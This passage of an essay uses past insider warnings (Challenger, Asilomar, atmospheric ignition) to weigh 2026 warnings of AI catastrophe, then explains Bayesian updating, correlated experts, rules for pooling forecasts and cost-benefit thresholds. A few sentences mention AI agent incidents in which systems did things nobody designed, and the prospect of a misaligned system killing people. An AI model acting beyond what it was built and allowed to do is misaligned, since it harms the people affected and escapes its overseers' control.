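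Good evidence supported the higher estimates. A safety officer had found that about 1 in 24 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the shuttle's boosters, had failed (121 of nearly 2,900). Feynman thought special care might bring this below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* describes how NASA set aside a similar historical rate and "decided to assume" 1 in 1,000.

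Earlier flights had also shown physical signs of trouble. Hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. Officials noted that the erosion had gone only a third as deep as a ring could stand, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all. Any erosion meant that engineers did not understand the joint, so they could not know how deep the erosion would go next time. Before the last launch, engineers warned that the weather was much colder than on any earlier flight, and managers overruled them.

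NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of exactly two losses was about 24% if the risk on each flight was 1 in 100, and less than one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000.

The engineers were nevertheless too optimistic. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) reports that NASA later put the risk at about 1 in 10 for each of the 16 flights up to and including Challenger's last. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) calculates that a detailed analysis just before that flight would have found only about a fifth of the true risk. The rest came from dangers that people had not recognised or had not taken seriously enough. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the shuttle became little safer over its first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with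 the main causes of risk.

NASA had also made the opposite mistake. Jones recounts that an analysis for the Apollo programme gave it less than a 5% chance of success, and that the agency's head stopped such studies for fear of the numbers' effect. Apollo then reached the Moon without losing an astronaut in space. The analysis may have been far too gloomy, but Jones credits the success to the engineers' early awareness of the danger. If so, alarm about the risks helped to prevent the predicted disasters. This makes old warnings hard to judge, because a warning that people act on can look like a false alarm afterwards.

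### Recombinant DNA: fears that proved too high

In July 1974 a group of leading molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. Their letter in *Science* covered two kinds of experiment, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. One gave bacteria resistance genes that their species lacked. The other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that can carry genes into bacteria. The biologists feared that the experiments might turn a harmless microbe into one that caused disease or cancer. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

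In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California decided that recombinant DNA research could continue under strict rules. Two of its organisers, Berg and Singer (1995), wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the conference had few data to go on. Some scientists had been certain that the work risked disaster, while others had argued from intuition and expertise that it posed no risk. Berg and Singer reported that the overwhelming opinion by 1995 was that the second group had been right, because researchers had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, put the number of such experiments in the hundreds of millions.

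These biologists had inside knowledge, and they spoke up even though, as Berg points out, they had every reason to want to be left alone and the pause held up their own research. Their knowledge and their willingness to delay their work did not make the danger real. But they had asked for time to investigate the risk, not predicted a disaster, so the later safety record does not show that the pause was a mistake. Regulators started with strict containment and relaxed the rules as evidence came in.

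### Igniting the atmosphere: a fear that physicists could calculate

During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller worried that the first atomic bomb might set fire to the air. The bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the energy released might heat the surrounding air enough to spread the reaction around the world. Teller took the problem to colleagues including Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical division, as Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts.

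Fusion could spread only if it released energy faster than the hot air lost it. Physicists concluded before the first test in July 1945 that this would not happen, though the best-known written calculation dates from 1946. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the calculation's conclusion that "energy losses to radiation always overcompensate the gains". At extreme temperatures the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, but no bomb then under consideration could make the air that hot. The three physicists who wrote the calculation still wanted more work done, because their argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support. In 1979 physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory ruled out a runaway reaction in the air or the oceans.

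NASA's safety factor of three was much weaker evidence than the physicists' 1.6, because NASA had no reliable theory of how the damage grew. Its officials simply compared the damage they happened to have seen with the damage that would destroy the seal, whereas the physicists had laws that described both the energy gained and the energy lost.

### What set the correct judgements apart

The shuttle engineers had a record of rocket failures and the bomb physicists had an energy calculation, both of which a sceptic could check. The biologists of 1974 could describe how a disaster might happen but had hardly any data. The colleagues who told them there was no risk had hardly any either, and they turned out to be right. People can be right without evidence they can show to others, but then a listener has no good way to tell whether they are.

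The AI warnings of 2026 share features with several earlier ones. AI's growing ability has a measurable record, much as solid-fuel rockets did. The agent incidents resemble the eroded O-rings, because the systems did things nobody had designed them to do, and the lack of a disaster so far is poor evidence that they are safe. But engineers knew how a burnt-through seal could destroy a shuttle, whereas nobody has an equally firm account of how a misaligned system would kill everyone, or a calculation showing that it could not. On that question, AI researchers are closer to the biologists of 1974, and they may find it harder to answer, since tests on today's models may not reveal what a much more capable one would do.

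Three warnings are too few to show how often insiders are right. Challenger's engineers were right to worry and the other two fears came to nothing, but even if these cases were drawn at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The sample also isn't random, because people remember some warnings far better than others. Suppose insiders have given 1,000 serious warnings and 50 were correct. If historians remember 80% of the correct ones and 2% of the false alarms, the books will contain 40 correct warnings and 19 false ones. A reader would conclude that insiders are right 68% of the time, when the true figure is 5%.

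## How to combine conflicting expert opinions

Someone who can't check the experts' reasoning still has to form a view from estimates that differ by a factor of ten or more. Part of the gap exists because the experts are answering different questions. How to handle the remaining disagreement depends on how much an expert's opinion should change a listener's own, how independent the experts are, and whose judgement deserves the most weight.

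### Matching the questions

Comparing estimates means choosing one outcome, deadline and set of conditions, then converting the figures that can be converted and dropping the rest. For example, the question could be whether an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity by the end of 2036. Hubinger's estimate for extinction puts his answer above 10%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the risk for 2030 and 2050. If the risk builds up evenly between those dates, the median expert's figure for 2036 is about 0.4% with slow AI progress and 2.2% with rapid progress. If the two are equally likely, the combined figure is about 1.3%. Hubinger's minimum is about eight times that, and the gap is larger if his actual estimate is well above his minimum.

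Christiano's 15% for loss of control and Hinton's undated 10% don't convert. Anyone who includes them has to invent the missing parts.

Experts' estimates also depend on the precautions they assume. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that Saeri and colleagues' experts gave 18 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, but only five when they assumed cost-effective precautions. Two experts who seem to disagree about AI may therefore only disagree about what governments and companies will do.

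### Updating on a wave of warnings

The panel made its forecasts before the September warnings, so its 1.3% can serve as a starting probability. How far the warnings should move it depends on their likelihood ratio.

Suppose two readers agree that if a catastrophe were coming by 2036, there would be a 75% chance of insiders issuing warnings like those of 2026. The cautious reader thinks a close-knit field that has long feared this outcome would have a 50% chance of issuing them during a year of fast progress even if no catastrophe were coming. Her likelihood ratio is 0.75 ÷ 0.5, or 1.5. The generous reader thinks employees would seldom say such things about their own company without strong reasons, so he puts that chance at 15%, which gives a ratio of 5.

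| Starting probability | After the warnings, ratio 1.5 | After the warnings, ratio 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.5% |
| 1.3% | 1.9% | 6% |
| 5% | 7% | 21% |
| 20% | 27% | 56% |

The starting probability affects the answer far more than the ratio does. Replacing the cautious ratio with the generous one roughly doubles or triples the answer, while moving from the top row to the bottom one multiplies it by more than 100. A reader who starts with the panel's 1.3% would need a ratio of more than 8 to reach Hubinger's 10%.

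Such a high ratio is hard to justify, because people also warn about disasters that are then averted. Suppose one in ten of the futures without a catastrophe is a narrow escape, in which the danger was real and insiders were just as likely to warn as in the futures with one. Even if nobody raised a false alarm in the other nine, the chance of warnings without a catastrophe would be 0.1 × 75%, or 7.5%. The ratio could then be no higher than 10.

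The starting probability must also leave out the evidence the reader is about to add. Someone whose 20% comes from years of reading warnings by AI safety researchers has already counted much of what Hubinger and his colleagues said in September, so multiplying by 5 would count it again.

### Why ten colleagues are not ten witnesses

Treating the whole wave of warnings as one piece of evidence avoids the common mistake of updating separately on every person who speaks. If colleagues share an error, asking more of them won't reveal it.

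Suppose each of n people makes an estimate whose error has variance σ² (the average squared error), and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. A ρ of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and a ρ of 1 means everyone makes the same error. The variance of the group's average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

An average of m fully independent people would have a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of people:

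m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten people with ρ = 0.6 count as 10 ÷ 6.4, or about 1.6, independent people. A hundred count as about 1.66, and adding more can never bring the total to 1 ÷ ρ, or about 1.67. Clemen and Winkler (1985) described such upper limits as "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*.

The same effective number of independent opinions applies to likelihood ratios if the errors follow a bell curve. Suppose ten colleagues all warn of a danger, and one such warning alone would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If their errors were independent, the combined ratio would be 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which would raise a 1% probability to 37%. If their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.6, the ten warnings count as about 1.56 independent ones. The combined ratio is then 1.5 raised to the power of 1.56, or about 1.9, which raises the 1% probability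 to only 1.9%.

A large group can also look more reliable than it is. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, considers twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their scores cuts the random noise to 29% of one evaluator's, so the result looks precise. But it reduces bias only about as much as averaging the scores of 1.1 evaluators with independent biases would.

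Nobody has measured ρ for AI researchers, but it has been measured for AI models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the models were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time. Unanimous independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. People at rival laboratories may share more or fewer errors than these models do.

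ρ measures shared errors, not agreement. Ten astronomers who agree about an eclipse may have reached the answer by ten separate calculations. For AI, a witness with a different background is worth far more than another colleague. Adding 90 colleagues to the ten above raises the effective number by only 0.1, but adding one person whose errors are unrelated to theirs raises it by 1, if the average gives that person enough weight. An expert on war or infrastructure who had examined the risk from scratch might come close to being such a person.

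The formula applies equally to sceptics. Superforecasters tend to start by assuming that the world changes slowly, and if that is wrong for AI, most of them will be wrong for the same reason.

### Three ways to pool 15% and 1%

Suppose two experts answer the same question, one with 15% and the other with 1%. These figures are illustrative and don't represent the estimates from Christiano and the panel, who answered different questions.

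The simplest rule is to average the probabilities, which gives 8%. The second is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are 15 to 85 (0.176) and 1 to 99 (0.0101), and the square root of their product is 0.042, which is a probability of about 4%. The third is to multiply the odds and then correct for the starting probability that the experts shared:

combined odds = first odds × second odds ÷ starting odds

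Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, worked out when each rule gives exactly the right answer.

| Rule | Result | Exactly right if |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 8% | One expert's view of the situation is correct, and each is equally likely to be the one |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4% | Both started at 50% and have separate evidence, but each reports the square of the odds it justifies |
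| Multiplied odds, starting at 1% | 15% | Both started at 1% and have separate evidence |
| Multiplied odds, starting at 5% | 3.3% | Both started at 5% and have separate evidence |
| Multiplied odds, starting at 50% | 0.2% | Both started at 50% and have separate evidence |

The third rule can give almost any answer because it depends on what each expert learned. If both started at 1%, the first expert found strong evidence of danger and the second found nothing, so the answer is 15%. If both started at 50%, each found strong evidence of safety, and their combined evidence is stronger than either's alone, so the answer is below 1%.

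Choosing the wrong rule can lead to worse decisions. Tammet and colleagues simulated gamblers who bet using probabilities pooled from two reports. When the reports came from separate evidence, averaging produced a growth rate 21% lower than the correct rule did. When only one report applied, multiplying the odds lost money.

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues for averaging. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric rule gives each event 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5%. Averaging gives each a third. The post also argues that decisions should give heavy weight to the chance that the more worried expert is right, which the geometric rule can almost erase. If one engineer says a bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing today and another says one in a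 billion, the geometric rule gives about 1 in 32,000. The average is 25%, and most people would stay off the bridge at that risk.

A reader of the post replied with an example about a lottery. Nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The average is about 1%, which would make a ticket seem worth buying, while the geometric rule gives about 1 in 20 million. We know that the tenth person is wrong and has distorted the average, because anyone can calculate the true odds. Nobody can do that calculation for AI catastrophe, so it is harder to dismiss either the high or the low estimate as a mistake.

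Research on past forecasts mostly favours the geometric rule or the median. According to another commenter on the post, both consistently beat averages on yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Studies also find that the plain average is usually too close to 50%, as *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) explains. If ten people each have a different clue that rain is likely, and each says 70%, someone with all ten clues would be more confident than that. Forecasters therefore often "extremise" a pooled estimate by pushing it towards 0% or 100%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that when forecasters have different amounts of information, a small push is more likely to help than to hurt.

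Extremising could badly mislead a reader about rare disasters, though, because it treats every estimate below 50% as evidence of safety. Suppose two experts start at 1%, find separate evidence of danger, and each move to 5%. The correct combined estimate is about 22%, but extremising would push it below 5%. Most questions in forecasting studies also get an answer within months, so the studies are a good guide to pooling opinions about next year's AI models but a much poorer one for extinction.

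For the question about 2036, averaging Hubinger's minimum of 10% with the panel's 1.3% gives a little under 6%, and the geometric rule gives 3.7%. Both methods give Hubinger's estimate the same weight as the whole panel's. That is too much if his errors are as large as any other expert's, but less excessive if he speaks for a group of insiders and the panellists share many of the same errors.

### Whose judgement should count most

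One policy is to defer to people inside AI companies, because they have used models that nobody outside has seen. Similarly, a passenger who heard an aircraft's engineers call it unsafe would be foolish to wait for a statistician's opinion. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, the philosopher Elga (2006) calls an adviser a guru if you defer to her completely. Even with a guru, you should believe what she would believe if she also had your evidence. An outsider who knows something an insider has overlooked, such as how strongly the insider's workplace selects for worried people, should therefore adjust the insider's probability estimate.

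Insiders also disagree with one another, and their advantage is mainly in knowing how soon powerful AI will arrive, so a reader could defer to them on timing alone. If they convinced her that rapid progress was certain, she would use the panel's figure for rapid progress, and her estimate for 2036 would rise from 1.3% to 2.2%, still far below 10%. Most of the gap between Hubinger and the panel is therefore about how dangerous powerful AI would be, where insiders have less of an advantage. However, the panel's rapid scenario does not include a runaway intelligence explosion, so an insider who expects one would consider 2.2% too low even for a reader who defers only on timing.

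A second policy is to defer to the people with the best forecasting record. A record is harder to fake than confidence or credentials, and relying on it protects the listener from being swayed by the best storyteller. But this policy requires many relevant results. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* explains why methods that treat all forecasters as equally skilled often beat more sophisticated ones. With little data, estimates of each person's skill contain so much error that using them makes the combined forecast worse. The few scores available from the 2022 tournament could justify giving some forecasters slightly more weight, but not ignoring one side.

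The third policy, which philosophers have debated at length, is to give everyone equal weight. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Suppose two equally skilled accountants check the same books, and one finds a profit while the other finds a loss. Elga thinks each should give the other's conclusion as much weight as their own. Otherwise, an accountant could decide she was the better of the two just by listing their disagreements and assuming her colleague had made most of the mistakes.

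Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, objects that giving both opinions equal weight ignores what the evidence supports. Suppose the evidence about some danger justifies 10%. One expert reads it correctly and says 10%, and the other mistakenly says 50%. Equal weight would move both to 30%, so a careless reading would become partly reasonable just because someone held it. Kelly thinks the experts should consider all the evidence, including the fact that a capable person disagrees. *Disagreement* (Frances and Matheson, 2018) also describes a "steadfast" view, on which people may keep their opinions despite the disagreement.

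Insiders and superforecasters have different evidence and different skills, so they are not peers in this sense. An outsider who can't tell which group has better judgement still has a good reason to give the two groups similar weight, because she has no justification for favouring one. Giving each person equal weight is harder to defend, because a group could then gain influence by hiring more people who think alike.

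The last policy is to set authority aside and judge the arguments. Fame doesn't make an argument better, and anyone can ask whether each step follows. Judging the arguments has exposed real gaps, such as the missing account of how AI would kill every last person. But a reader who relies on this policy alone may be persuaded by the better writer, and many of the premises concern experiments she can't repeat. If she also weighs expert opinion, she risks counting the same reasons twice. Once she has raised her estimate because Hubinger's argument convinced her, the fact that Hubinger believes it adds little.

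Combining these policies works better than following any one of them. Insiders' opinions deserve extra weight on how fast AI is advancing and whether companies have adequate safeguards, and those of people with good forecasting records deserve it on questions like the ones they have forecast. Neither group has earned deference on whether a superintelligence would kill people, so readers should rely mainly on the arguments for that question and stay somewhere between the two camps if they find the arguments inconclusive.

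### From a probability to a decision

A 1% risk and a 10% risk justify different actions only if some precaution is worth taking at 10% but not at 1%.

Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, and a one-year delay in AI development would remove a tenth of the risk. If the risk is 1%, the delay saves 0.1 × 1% × 800 million, or 0.8 million lives on average. If it is 10%, the delay saves 8 million. If the delay also holds up medical advances that would have saved 4 million people, it is worthwhile only when the risk is above 5%. The decision could then depend on the pooling rule, since the average of Hubinger's minimum and the panel's figure is above 5% and their geometric mean is below it. A programme of outside safety tests that removed as much risk but caused 100,000 deaths through delay would have a threshold of 0.125%, so people who put the risk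 at 1% and people who put it at 10% should both support it.

Other industries set limits on risk in advance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for reactors to suffer serious core damage no more than about once in 10,000 years of operation, or a 0.1% chance per reactor over ten years. A 1% risk over a decade is ten times that target, and a 10% risk is 100 times. US guidance for airliners sets a limit of about one in a billion per flight hour on the chance of any failure that would cause a catastrophic crash. Both 1% and 10% are intolerable by these standards, which apply to accidents that would kill far fewer people than an AI catastrophe. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, for example, killed nobody directly.

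MIT's summary of the survey by Saeri and colleagues makes a similar comparison, stating that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable and require action under most risk frameworks. The comparison is weaker for this survey because its definition of catastrophe included $100 billion in losses.

Axios observed that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a reactor. That is true of a holiday flight, but patients do accept a 10% risk of death from surgery when they would probably die without it. Someone who thinks advanced AI will cure most diseases, or that a reckless rival will build it anyway, may see the choice the same way. Regulators can also ground one type of aircraft while people fly on others, but a country that stops developing AI may not prevent other countries from continuing. The risk limits in other industries are therefore a good reason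 to demand that the risk from AI be reduced, but they don't show which policy would reduce it.

Critics object that this kind of reasoning can justify anything, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magical powers to save a trillion lives tomorrow. You think he is almost certainly lying, but by this reasoning you should hand over the wallet if the promise is large enough to outweigh the tiny chance that he can keep it. If you still refuse, he can promise more. Counting all possible future lives creates the same problem for estimates of extinction risk.

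One reply is that any choice has such tiny chances of both good and bad outcomes. If a ban on AI has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction, it may have a similar chance of causing it, for example by leaving people without the tools to stop a future plague. Nobody can tell which chance is larger, so they give no useful guidance. Another reply is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, although any cut-off is arbitrary.

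The objection is weak against someone who puts the risk at 1% and counts only people alive today. People routinely insure their homes against fires that are less likely than that in a given year, and the safety tests in the example above are worth doing at 1% even if future generations are ignored. The objection is much stronger against someone who can't defend any figure above one in a billion and relies on the size of the loss to justify acting.
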